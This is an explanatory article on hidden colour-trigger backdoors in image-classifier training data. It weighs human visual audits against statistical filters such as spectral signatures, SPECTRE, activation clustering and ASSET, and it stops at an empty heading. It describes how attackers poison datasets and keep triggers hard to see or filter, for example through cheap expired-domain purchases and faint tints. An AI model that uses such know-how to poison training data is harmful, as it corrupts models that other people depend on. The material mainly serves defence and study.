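# Human visual audits for hidden colour triggers in image training data

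## Background: poisoned images, colour triggers and the measurement of visibility

In machine learning, a backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training data and later activates with a particular signal. For an image classifier, a program that assigns a label such as "stop sign" to a picture, the signal is a change to the picture, known as the trigger. Triggers range from a bright sticker in one corner to a slight tint over the whole frame. Perhaps the simplest countermeasure is a visual audit, in which people look through a sample of the training images and flag any that seem altered. Its chances of catching a faint tint depend on how these attacks work and on what counts as a visible colour change.

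### How a backdoor enters through training data

An image classifier learns from a large collection of labelled pictures. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its total error over the collection as small as possible. Suppose an attacker has put the same faint mark on some of the pictures, and all the marked pictures carry the label "speed limit". A model that relies on the mark then makes fewer errors in training. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes the outcome as a strong correlation between the mark, or trigger, and the label the attacker chose.

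The training procedure does not have to change for this to happen. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) writes the total error as two sums, one over the clean images and one over the poisoned ones. A large network can often fit both sets of images. The trained model classifies clean images about as well as it would have without the poisoning, so an owner who tests it only on clean images finds nothing wrong.

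The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces the first such attack to BadNets, a 2017 study in which researchers stamped a small patch on some training images and changed their labels. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment on handwritten digits in which 10% of the training images were poisoned. The patch then produced the attackers' chosen wrong answer more than 99% of the time, while accuracy on clean digits fell by only 0.17%.

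A contractor who trains a model on a customer's behalf could add poisoned images that the customer never sees, and an audit of the customer's own files would not include them. Audits are relevant when an outsider slips poisoned images into a collection that somebody else will train on, because the trainer then holds those images and can inspect them.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheaply an outsider can poison a dataset. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When the domain behind an address expires, anyone can buy it and serve a different image. The researchers calculated that $60 would have let them control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. With $1,000, they could have controlled at least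 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets they studied, depending on the dataset. They knew of no real attack of this kind on a web-scale dataset, and six of the ten datasets adopted the integrity checks they recommended. NIST also considers poisoning hard to carry out in practice, and the cases it documents involve chatbots, spam filters and malware classifiers.

### Poison rate, attack success rate and labels

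Two numbers describe most attacks. The poison rate, r, is the share of training images that carry the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the poisoned model classifies as the attacker wants. Guo and colleagues exclude test images that already belong to the attacker's chosen class, because classifying those correctly would count as a success. A high success rate does not require a high poison rate. In one face-recognition attack they describe, where the trigger was a pair of black-framed glasses, poisoning about 0.01% of the training images was enough for a success rate above 90%, while the digit experiment used a thousand times that share.

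Attacks also differ in what they do to labels. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) defines dirty-label poisoning as an attack that changes the label of the poisoned image, typically to the target class. For example, a tinted photograph of a stop sign might carry the label "speed limit". In clean-label poisoning the label stays correct, so the tinted photograph with that label shows a speed-limit sign. An inspector can catch a dirty-label image by its tint or its wrong label, and Guo and colleagues expect people who check the data to spot the label easily in most cases. Only the tint can reveal a clean-label image, but clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned images, according to NIST. An outsider who buys expired domains cannot edit the captions in any case.

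In the standard form of either attack, all the poisoned images have the same label, so they make up a larger share of that class than of the whole dataset. For example, if a dataset has 50,000 images in ten equal classes, and 500 of them are clean-label poisoned images, the poison rate is 1% overall but 10% in the target class.

### Patches, spread patterns and colour shifts

A digital image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel usually holds three values from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. A mid-grey pixel is (128, 128, 128). The invented examples below show what each type of trigger does to such a pixel.

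A local patch overwrites only a few pixels. In a 32 by 32 pixel image, a 3 by 3 white square in one corner changes nine grey pixels to (255, 255, 255) and leaves the other 1,015 unchanged. The square is small but has hard edges, and anyone who looks at that corner will see it.

A pattern can be spread over an image by blending the two together. Each new pixel value is w times the pattern's value plus (1 − w) times the original, where w sets the strength of the blend. With w = 0.2, a grey pixel becomes (153, 153, 153) under a white part of the pattern and (102, 102, 102) under a black part. Lower values of w make the pattern fainter, but a viewer might still make out its shape against a plain background.

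A uniform colour shift adds the same amount to every pixel. If the amount is 4 units of red, a grey pixel at (128, 128, 128) becomes (132, 128, 128) and a brown one at (150, 100, 60) becomes (154, 100, 60). *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classes triggers that alter the image as a whole as transformation triggers, and a uniform shift fits best in that category. The shift adds no edge or shape that would stand out from its surroundings, and evening light or a camera's colour settings can produce much the same cast in an unpoisoned photograph. An inspector would have to judge that the whole picture is slightly too red, usually without a clean copy for comparison.

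### Visibility as a point on a curve

Vision scientists use the just-noticeable difference (JND) to measure how visible a change is, such as a tint added to an image. ASA Standards, the standards programme of the Acoustical Society of America, defines the JND as the smallest change that a person can correctly tell from a reference "in a specified fraction of trials". The experimenter chooses that fraction, so the JND is not a fixed boundary between seen and unseen changes.

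Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*, showed eight people three blob-like objects at a time, two of the same colour and one different, and asked them to pick the odd one out. Guessing gives 33.3% correct, and they set the threshold at the colour difference that gave 66.7%. Agosti, Hadnett-Hunter and Gegenfurtner (2026), in *Color discrimination in action*, used four colour patches in a virtual-reality game, where guessing gives 25% correct, and set the threshold at 62.5%. *Perceiving surface reflectance requires attention* (2026) has the same 25% guessing rate but uses a threshold of 60%. Each threshold is the midpoint between the guessing rate and the best score the analysis assumes is possible. That best score is 100% in the first two studies and 95% in the third, which allows for lapses of attention.

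Behind each cut-off is a psychometric function, the curve of accuracy against the size of the change. A common form, which *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* (2018) sets out, is

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x),

where x is the size of the change, γ the rate of correct guesses, λ the rate of lapses, and F a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. Suppose, for illustration, a three-choice task with no lapses and F(x) = 1 − 2^(−(x/T)²), where T is the threshold. Observers then score 44% at half the threshold, 67% at the threshold, 86% at one and a half times it and 96% at double. The exact figures depend on the assumed shape, but the slope is real: Agosti and colleagues found that performance rose smoothly with the colour difference. A change below the JND can still push answers above chance, and people will sometimes miss one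 that is well above it.

### CIELAB and colour difference

Red, green and blue values are a poor ruler for visibility, since equal steps in them do not look equal. In 1976 the International Commission on Illumination (CIE), which sets standards for light and colour, recommended a space called CIELAB as a better one. It gives every colour three coordinates: L* for lightness, a* for the range from green to red, and b* for the range from blue to yellow. The colour difference, ΔE, is the straight-line distance between two colours in that space, as CIE defines it:

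ΔE = √(ΔL*² + Δa*² + Δb*²).

The CIELAB standard, ISO/CIE's *Colorimetry — Part 4* (2019), calls the space only "approximately uniform". Still, CIELAB captures differences that pixel values do not. Adding 4 units of red to a mid-grey pixel moves it by a calculated 1.6 CIELAB units, while adding 4 of blue moves it by 2.3 and 4 of green by 3.0. These figures assume sRGB, the usual encoding for screens, and a correctly set display.

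Later formulae were designed to match human colour perception more closely. CIE's *Colorimetry-Part 6* (2022) describes one of them, CIEDE2000, as an extension of the 1976 formula with corrections. The two can give quite different numbers for the same pair of colours, so a ΔE means little unless the formula is known. There is also no official ΔE at which colours become distinguishable. *Validity of Formulae for Predicting Small Colour Differences* (Richter, Bračko and colleagues, 2019) compared five formulae on small differences, and the CIE committee behind the report could not agree on a numerical threshold.

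### Hits, false alarms and the inspector's criterion

A JND is measured with the reference on the screen and an observer who knows that one item differs, whereas an auditor sees one photograph and has to say "poisoned" or "clean". Signal detection theory is the usual model for such decisions. It assumes that the evidence of tampering an auditor perceives varies from image to image and is greater on average for poisoned images, but that the distributions for poisoned and clean images overlap. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two means in units of the distributions' common standard deviation. The auditor says "poisoned" when the evidence exceeds a criterion, c, measured from the midpoint between the means.

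The hit rate, h, is the share of poisoned images that the inspector flags, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of clean ones. Experimenters estimate the two hidden quantities from these rates. With z as the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ, the formulae in *Mistaking imagination for reality* (2021) are d′ = z(h) − z(f) and c = −½[z(h) + z(f)]. Solving the pair for h and f gives

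h = Φ(d′/2 − c) and f = Φ(−d′/2 − c).

Take an inspector with d′ = 1. At c = 0 the formulae give a hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 31%. If the same inspector becomes more cautious and moves to c = 1, hits fall to 31% and false alarms to 7%. The inspector's eyesight is the same in both cases, and only the willingness to say "poisoned" has changed. The calculated rates for three levels of sensitivity are:

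| Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | Hit rate (h) | False-alarm rate (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% |
| 1 | 1 | 31% | 7% |
| 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 2% |

At d′ = 0 the inspector flags clean and poisoned images equally often, so a flag carries no information, however many there are.

A uniform tint can have a low d′ even when it is easy to see beside the original. Suppose an inspector judged only the average colour of each photograph, clean photographs varied along the relevant direction with a standard deviation of 10 CIELAB units, and the trigger moved the average by 2 units. Then d′ would be 0.2, and at c = 0 the inspector would flag 54% of poisoned images and 46% of clean ones. All three inputs are assumptions, and a real inspector has better cues, such as a white shirt that looks pink.

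The formulae above also simplify by assuming that evidence varies equally with and without a target. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* (2026) warns that it often varies more when a target is present. If the spread for poisoned images were 1.25 times that for clean ones, the cautious inspector's hit rate would be 34% instead of 31%, a small error compared with the uncertainty about d′.

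### Three views of visual audits

One view is that inspection is futile because an attacker can always choose a tint that people cannot see. A second is that screening should be left to statistical filters, which automatically flag suspicious images from pixel statistics or a model's internal features and can check every image in the set. A third is that audits add protection if their designers choose the sample and the viewing conditions to suit the measured limits of colour vision. There appears to be no published trial of such an audit, so any estimate of how much it would catch has to combine separate bodies of evidence. Which view is right depends on how large a colour change people can detect in a photograph and whether a fainter trigger still works. It also depends on what happens to inspectors' threshold for flagging an image when almost every image is clean, how many images they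 would have to examine to encounter a poisoned one and flag it, and whether people would catch the poisoned datasets that filters miss.

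## The view that inspection is futile because people cannot see the triggers

People who design backdoor attacks try to evade human inspection, and many report that they have succeeded. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) built a trigger that bends an image very slightly and called it "imperceptible by even sharp-eyed people". In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hid triggers in computer-generated training images and described them as "effectively imperceptible to human inspection even when annotators are warned". If they are right, inspecting more images or inspecting them more patiently would not help.

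The case rests partly on how faint triggers are and partly on the attacker's ability to choose the conditions before any audit. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes a way to choose images with busy backgrounds, where a blended pattern is much harder to notice than on plain white. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* that some attacks put a weaker trigger into the training images than the one that later activates the backdoor. An auditor would see only the weaker one. According to *Flashy Backdoor* (2024), datasets are also often so large that looking for triggers by eye is impractical.

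### Inspection tests with human participants

Nguyen and Tran's test became the model for later ones. They took 25 photographs of traffic signs, made a warped copy of each and mixed the 50 images together. Forty people learned how the attack works, then judged whether each image was genuine. They accepted 38.6% of the warped images as genuine, compared with 8.7% of images with a patch and 1.4% of images with a blended pattern. Nguyen and Tran called these percentages of wrong answers fooling rates, and considered 38.6% "not far away" from the 50% expected from random guessing.

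In *BppAttack*, Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022) ran the same kind of test on a colour trigger. Their attack reduces the number of levels in each colour channel, from 256 to 32 by default, and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels to hide banding. Forty people accepted 50.7% of the altered images and rejected 48.1% of the clean ones, about what random guessing would produce.

Xiang and colleagues showed 20 briefed participants images in groups of five, one poisoned and four clean, with 200 groups for each of three datasets. Participants picked the wrong image 80.78%, 80.43% and 79.45% of the time, close to the 80% expected from guessing.

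*Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses an image generator to paint an ordinary object, such as a dog harness, into a picture as the trigger. Forty people tried to tell 10 images with a painted harness from 10 photographs in which the dog really wore one. They accepted 58.5% of the poisoned images as genuine and rejected 44.0% of the genuine ones. People could see the harness but could not tell that someone had planted it. A tint that passes for evening light would be hard to recognise as a trigger for the same reason, so the case against inspection does not strictly require an invisible trigger.

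The test closest to a real audit is in *META-SIFT*, a paper about defence by Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022). They recruited 48 professionals from three data-labelling companies. Each checked one set of 1,000 small, labelled images, 10% of them poisoned, and three people checked each of the 16 sets. The professionals missed only 10.8% of dirty-label poisoned images, which fits the earlier expectation that wrong labels are easy to spot, but they missed more than 86% of poisoned images with correct labels. They also flagged 9.13% of the clean images. The trial tested ordinary inspection rather than an audit designed around the limits of colour vision, but it is the strongest evidence that a casual look at clean-label data achieves little.

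### What a fooling rate measures

A fooling rate on poisoned images has no fixed chance level when people judge images one at a time. Someone who calls 61% of all images poisoned, without looking, will accept about 39% of the poisoned ones and reject about 61% of the clean ones. Nguyen and Tran's participants rejected only 17.4% of the clean ones. With equal numbers of clean and poisoned images, only the average of the two error rates has a fixed chance level, which is 50%. The participants averaged 28%.

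Sensitivity, d′, uses both error rates. The participants flagged 61.4% of warped images, so h = 0.614 and f = 0.174, and

d′ = z(0.614) − z(0.174) ≈ 0.29 + 0.94 ≈ 1.2,

with a criterion of about 0.3, slightly on the cautious side. The table applies the same calculation to the other tests that report both rates. All the d′ values are calculated from rates pooled over participants.

| Test | Trigger | Poisoned images flagged (h) | Clean images flagged (f) | Calculated d′ |
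|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Tran | Warping | 61.4% | 17.4% | 1.2 |
| Wang, Zhai and Ma | Warping | 58.0% | 21.8% | 1.0 |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues | Warping | 57.7% | 28.5% | 0.8 |
| Wang, Zhai and Ma | Fewer colour levels | 49.3% | 48.1% | 0.0 |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues | Fewer colour levels | 86.2% | 29.0% | 1.6 |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues | Painted harness | 41.5% | 44.0% | −0.1 |
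| Zeng and colleagues | Five clean-label triggers | Under 14% | 9.1% | Under 0.3 |

Three groups of participants could detect the warping trigger, though unreliably, so it is not imperceptible. Nguyen and Tran noticed that in the images people caught most often, a round sign that was not quite round or a straight edge that curved slightly gave the trigger away. Participants didn't need the original image because they knew what a traffic sign should look like. The white shirt that looks pink, mentioned earlier, would be a similar cue to a tint.

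The results for the colour trigger are harder to reconcile. People were at chance in the first test and caught 86% of the altered images in the second. The first test used traffic signs from a dataset that the researchers processed at 32 by 32 pixels, while the second study used photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Image size may explain the gap, or the second study may have used a stronger version of the trigger. Either way, the first test covered only 40 people, one version of the trigger and one set of pictures, so it does not show that people cannot see a reduction in colour levels.

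Neither result transfers directly to a uniform tint. Spreading the rounding errors keeps the average colour of each small area almost unchanged, so the visible trace is a fine grain, not a colour cast. None of the triggers in the table is a uniform colour shift like the one in Color Backdoor, an attack that a later section covers.

### Choosing one image of five

The tasks behind Xiang and colleagues' 80% and Nguyen and Tran's 38.6% have different chance levels, so the higher figure doesn't mean that inspectors did twice as badly. Under the standard model, a person with d′ = 1 would be wrong a calculated 51% of the time when picking the one poisoned image out of five, but would miss 31% of poisoned images when judging images singly with a criterion of zero.

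Choosing among five images is also easier than auditing in some respects. Participants know that exactly one image is poisoned, so they only have to pick the most suspicious one. An auditor does not know this and must also decide how suspicious an image has to be before flagging it. A good score on this task would therefore be weak evidence of how many images an auditor would flag, but a score at chance counts against audits, because people failed even with the extra help.

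The failure does not appear to be due to a small sample. It is unclear from the paper whether every participant judged all 200 groups, but even with only 200 independent judgements per dataset, the upper end of a 95% interval around the best result would be about 26% correct, equivalent to a d′ of roughly 0.25. The claim that people cannot see the trigger therefore holds up well for this trigger and these images. However, the images were generated, and Xiang and colleagues say that flaws in generated images make triggers harder to identify, so triggers might be easier to see in ordinary photographs.

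Other papers set different tasks. In *Megatron* (2024), volunteers saw a clean image and its poisoned version side by side and picked the poisoned one. For about half of the poisoned images, fewer than 48% of the answers were correct, close to the 50% expected from guessing. That figure covers only the less visible half, and the most visible images matter more because an auditor needs only a few conspicuous ones to suspect a dataset. *Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2022) asked 15 people to rate how perceptible each trigger was, with the originals on view. Its own attack scored about 4 out of 5, where 5 is the least perceptible, but such a rating cannot be converted into a hit rate. In *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), which hides logos in training images, evaluators accepted or rejected each image as if they were about to train a model on it, which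 is closer to an auditor's job.

### Tests with too many poisoned images

Half of the images in the single-image tests were poisoned, except in Zeng and colleagues' test, where 10% were. An auditor might face a dataset in which 1% or far fewer are poisoned. If an inspector had the same hit and false-alarm rates as Nguyen and Tran's participants, 78% of the flagged images would be poisoned when half of all the images were. At a prevalence of 1%, the calculated share falls to 3.4%, or 28 clean images flagged for every poisoned one. The hit and false-alarm rates would probably change too, since people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, as a later section discusses.

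The 20% in Xiang and colleagues' test is realistic for an auditor who looks only at the target class, because their attack poisons 20% of the images in that class. But the auditor does not know which class the attacker has chosen, and in a dataset with ten equal classes, only 2% of all images would be poisoned.

A small pilot on text shows how hard it is to make such a test realistic. In *SteganoBackdoor* (2025), six doctoral students in machine learning searched 100 sentences, one of them poisoned, without knowing whether any were. Two found the poisoned sentence. The researchers declined to draw conclusions, partly because even 1% was an "artificially high poison prevalence".

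### Missing details about the viewing conditions

These reports include almost no information about what participants saw on their screens. An image of 32 by 32 pixels, shown at its original size on an ordinary monitor, is less than a centimetre wide. Enlarged ten times, it looks blocky or blurred, depending on the software. Either effect could hide or expose a trigger, and Nguyen and Tran do not state which their participants saw. Xiang and colleagues do not report the display, the size of the images on it or the viewing time. The screen's colour settings can also affect how visible a colour trigger is.

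Each set of 50 images in the traffic-sign tests also contained both versions of all 25 photographs, so participants who remembered one version could compare it with the other, which an auditor could not do. Wang, Chen and colleagues note that in a real attack nobody compares poisoned images directly with the originals. The d′ of 1.2 may therefore overstate how well an auditor would do, even if the small images lowered it.

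Forty observers are enough for a stable average, but 25 photographs are a narrow sample of what a dataset contains. The papers also report pooled or average error rates, which don't show how much individuals differed. If a few participants had a d′ of 2 and the rest were guessing, an organisation could hire those few as inspectors.

More basically, two of the studies, by Nguyen and Tran and by Wang, Zhai and Ma, assume that the attacker controls the whole training process and hands over a finished model. As with the contractor described earlier, the customer has no poisoned images to inspect. The tests in these studies are informative about human vision, but a training-data audit is not meant to stop the attacks they cover.

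### Similarity scores in place of observers

Many attack papers use no human observers and infer that a trigger is invisible from a score that compares the poisoned image with the clean one. The practice goes back at least to *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019), which defined invisibility by two such scores. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, used image-quality scores to conclude that most attacks have "good stealthiness".

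The simplest score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels. It depends only on the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes in pixel values:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE).

A higher PSNR means a smaller change. Adding 4 units to every pixel in any one colour channel gives a PSNR of 40.9 dB, but on mid-grey, as calculated earlier, the step in CIELAB units is nearly twice as large for green as for red. PSNR also ignores where the change is. The 3 by 3 white square from the earlier example is plainly visible on a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, where its PSNR is 26.6 dB. *IU* (2026) describes triggers with values from 26 to 34 dB as "visually imperceptible". On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same square has a PSNR of 43.5 dB, which is higher than that of the faint tint from the 4-unit change.

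The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small areas of two images, and 1 means a perfect match. It detects colour casts poorly because a uniform shift leaves contrast and structure unchanged. Adding 30 units of red to a mid-grey area turns it dusty pink, a calculated change of 12.6 CIELAB units, but the SSIM, averaged over the three colour channels with the usual constants, is still 0.99.

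Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) uses a neural network trained on photographs to imitate human judgements of similarity, with a score of 0 meaning a perfect match. It is the best motivated of the three measures, but it still needs data from observers to link scores to detection rates. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes scores below 0.29 as "well within the imperceptibility threshold". It also reports scores below 0.11 for standard patch and blended triggers, which would make them invisible too. However, Nguyen and Tran's participants caught 91% of the patched images and 99% of the blended ones. The datasets and trigger settings differ, but detection rates this high make 0.29 hard to accept as a limit of human vision.

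Some attack researchers share these doubts. Wang, Zhai and Ma write that SSIM and simple pixel distances do not match human vision, so they started from research on eyesight. Tajalli and colleagues measured ten attacks with a range of scores and found that small patches scored well on measures of total change but poorly on a measure of the largest single change. They advise against basing a claim of stealth on any single score or on visual inspection alone.

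Defenders of the scores would probably reply that the scores are easy to compute, repeatable, and able to cover thousands of images where a user study covers 25. That is a fair reason to use them to compare stronger and weaker versions of one trigger. Defenders might add that the precise threshold hardly matters, since an attacker who fears detection can always weaken the trigger further. This argument is stronger, but it assumes that the weaker trigger still works, and in *IU*'s experiments the attack success rate fell as the PSNR rose.

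## The view that statistical filters should do the screening

A trigger that people cannot see must still affect the model for the backdoor to work, so poisoned images must differ from clean ones in some way that a computer can measure. Supporters of statistical filters conclude that a program should look for this difference directly. A program can check all 50,000 images in a dataset where an auditor might look at 1,000, fatigue does not affect it, and it can detect a change of one unit in one colour channel.

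In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) put the argument in mathematical form. If a detector's error is the average of its miss rate and its false-alarm rate, the lowest possible error is ½(1 − TV). TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and poisoned images, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If poisoned images never occur naturally, TV is 1 and a perfect detector exists. However, the result does not show how to find that detector, and its premise is doubtful for a slight tint, since clean photographs can have the same colour cast.

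### Colour statistics

Perhaps the simplest filter computes each image's average colour and flags images that are far from the average for their class. In the earlier example, the trigger moved a photograph's average colour by 2 CIELAB units, against a natural spread of 10, so even a program that measures the average exactly has a d′ of only 0.2 for a single image.

Pooling many images helps more. In a class of 5,000 images, 10% of them tinted, the class average moves by 0.2 units. The standard error of that average is 10/√5,000, or 0.14, so the shift is only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. If half the class were tinted, the shift would be 1 unit, or 7 standard errors. These calculations assume that the user knows what the average should be, which requires a trusted set of similar photographs. Even a clear shift would show only that something is wrong with the class,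 not which images to remove.

A colour histogram, which counts the pixels at each value, might detect a change too small for a person to see. Suppose someone added 4 units of red to every pixel in many of a class's images. Those images would then have no red values below 4. Photographs with deep shadows often have some, so a class in which many dark photographs have none would look suspicious. Resizing or compressing the images afterwards could erase this trace.

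Experiments with other triggers found little signal in raw pixels. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, sorted images of handwritten digits into two groups by their pixel values. With 10% of the images poisoned, the grouping was right for 58.6% of all the images, whereas calling every image clean would have been right for 90%. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also found the signal in raw pixels too weak. Both teams did far better with measurements taken inside a trained model.

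### Spectral signatures

A neural network turns an image into successive lists of numbers, known as features, before it picks a label. In a poisoned dataset the trigger is a strong clue to the label, so training tends to amplify it in the features. To exploit this, Tran and colleagues train a model on the suspect data and then, for each class:

1. Compute the features of every image with that label.
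2. Subtract the class's average features from those of each image, which centres the data on zero.
3. Find the direction in which the centred features vary most.
4. Score each image by the square of its position along that direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones.

They then train a new model on the remaining images.

The invented class below has ten images with two features each. The averages of the two features are 6 and 3.

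| Images | Features | Centred features | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 clean | (4, 4) | (−2, 1) | 4 |
| 4 clean | (5, 2) | (−1, −1) | 1 each |
| 2 clean | (5, 4) | (−1, 1) | 1 each |
| 1 clean | (6, 4) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 poisoned | (10, 4) | (4, 1) | 16 |
| 1 poisoned | (10, 2) | (4, −1) | 16 |

The first feature has a variance of 4.2, the second has a variance of 1.0, and the two are uncorrelated, so the direction of greatest variance lies along the first feature. Each image's score is the square of its centred first feature. A user who expects two poisoned images removes the three images with the highest scores, which are the two poisoned images and the clean image with a score of 4.

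The method depends on the poisoned images standing out in the direction of greatest variance. If the second feature's spread were three times as large, its variance would be 9.0, and the filter would score images by that feature instead, giving all ten images a score of 9.

Tran and colleagues proved that the filter can separate poisoned images from clean ones if the two groups' average features are far enough apart relative to their spread. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. If the averages are at least σ√(6/ε) apart, a cut-off on the score misclassifies less than a fraction ε of each group. That distance works out to 7.7σ when 10% of the class is poisoned and 24.5σ when 1% is. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, and the filter can work at shorter distances, but rarer poisoned images generally have to differ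 more from clean ones.

The team tested the filter on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten equal classes, with triggers such as a single coloured pixel. When they added 500 poisoned images to one class, the filter missed at most 7 in the main results. When they added 250, it missed up to 57. Models trained on the filtered data responded to the trigger about as rarely as models trained without it.

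The number of clean images lost depends on whether the user knows the target class. Someone who doesn't know it has to apply the filter to all ten classes. If the assumed number of poisoned images is 250, the filter removes 375 images per class, or 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of them would be clean, a calculated 7% of the dataset.

### SPECTRE and robust covariance

To keep clean variation from hiding the poisoned images, *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) rescales the features so that clean images vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. In the modified example, the clean images have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the first feature and 3 on the second. Dividing each feature by its clean standard deviation puts the poisoned images 10 units from the clean average on the first feature, while no clean image is more than 2 units away.

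A real user does not know which images are clean. SPECTRE therefore uses robust estimators, which can approximate the average and covariance of the clean majority even when a small share of the data is corrupted. The model had 4,096 features, too many for a reliable estimate from 5,000 images, so the method first reduces them to a smaller number of directions. It then scores each image by

τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ − I)/(‖Σ‖ − 1)),

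where h is the image's whitened features, Σ the covariance of all the whitened features, and I the identity matrix. At α = 0 every direction counts equally, and at very large α only the direction of greatest variance counts. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, a compromise that works whether the poisoned images stand out in one direction or several.

SPECTRE greatly improved on spectral signatures when few images were poisoned. When a CIFAR-10 class contained 125 images poisoned with a single-pixel trigger, the attack success rate was 63% without a filter. Filtering with spectral signatures raised it to 83% because it removed clean images and left the poisoned ones, while SPECTRE cut it to zero. In a clean-label test with 62 poisoned images, SPECTRE found all of them and spectral signatures found none.

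SPECTRE also identifies the target class, and did so correctly in every test where the attack success rate exceeded 33%. With 250 poisoned images, a user would then lose only about 125 clean ones, or 0.25% of the dataset. The user still has to supply an estimate of how many images are poisoned.

Whitening doesn't help if the features of clean and poisoned images overlap in every direction. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack designed to produce this overlap. Its tests put 100 poisoned images in a class of 800, then applied the spectral filter to that class and let it remove 135 images. In most tests, the filter found none of the poisoned images.

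### Activation clustering

Activation clustering, from Chen and colleagues, looks for two groups of images within a class instead of one unusual direction. The model labels a poisoned stop sign "speed limit" because of its trigger and a genuine speed-limit sign because of its content, so the two should produce different features. For each class, the method takes features from the model's last hidden layer, reduces them to about ten dimensions, and sorts the images into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each image to the nearer of two centres and recalculates the centres as the clusters change.

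K-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the user needs a way to tell whether either is poisoned. One way is to compare their sizes. In the tests, clean classes split roughly in half, or 70 to 30 at worst, while in a poisoned class the smaller cluster's share matched the share of poisoned images. A slower but more reliable way is to train a new model without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify the removed images. If it classifies most of them as stop signs, their "speed limit" labels are probably false. This check relies on wrong labels, so it does not work for clean-label poisoning. Chen and colleagues also suggested showing each cluster to a person as a mosaic of small pictures before removing anything.

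Clustering correctly sorted nearly 100% of the digit images when 10% of each class was poisoned, and all of the traffic signs when the poisoned share was 15% or 33%. Abbasi and colleagues still consider spectral and activation filters effective against many patch-style and dirty-label attacks.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) shows how much the performance of statistical filters depends on the poison rate. The attack put a small white square on CIFAR-10 images and changed their labels. Activation clustering found 92% of the poisoned images at a poison rate of 1% and 96% at 5%, but none at 10%. For spectral signatures, the chance that a random poisoned image scored higher than a random clean one fell from 93% to 81% to 55% at the same three rates, ending close to the 50% expected from random scores.

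The likely explanation is that a poison rate of 10% adds 5,000 mislabelled images to the 5,000 genuine ones in the target class, so half the class is poisoned. To avoid false alarms in clean classes, Tamang flags a cluster only if it holds at most 35% of its class. The average used by spectral signatures also lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups, so both get similar squared scores. An attacker would rarely need so many poisoned images, but the result shows that a filter can fail completely while the attack succeeds 97% of the time. On clean CIFAR-10 data, clustering flagged nothing in three of five runs and about 3% of the images in the other two.

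### ASSET and training on the suspect data

The filters above examine the features of an ordinary trained model. Pan and colleagues instead train a detector to respond differently to poisoned images. They start with 1,000 images known to be clean and alternate between two steps. One step adjusts the detector to make its class scores as equal as possible on these images. The other makes the scores as unequal as possible on the suspect dataset. The two steps roughly cancel out for clean images in that dataset. Poisoned images have no counterpart among the 1,000 clean ones, so their scores end up very uneven.

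When poisoned images are rare, the second step acts almost entirely on clean images and the contrast fades. ASSET therefore uses a small additional model to pick out the most suspicious images in each batch and applies the second step only to those. To set the final cut-off, it fits a bell curve to the half of the dataset that looks cleanest and flags any image that would be extremely unlikely under that curve. This method doesn't need an estimate of the poison rate, but it does require that no more than half the dataset is poisoned.

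ASSET found 91% to 100% of the poisoned images in seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and removed 0% to 8% of the clean ones. The attack success rate afterwards was below 10% in every case. One of the attacks, a clean-label method called Narcissus, poisoned only 25 of the 50,000 images. ASSET found 23 of them, and the best of seven other filters found 3.

### Loss curves and the latest results

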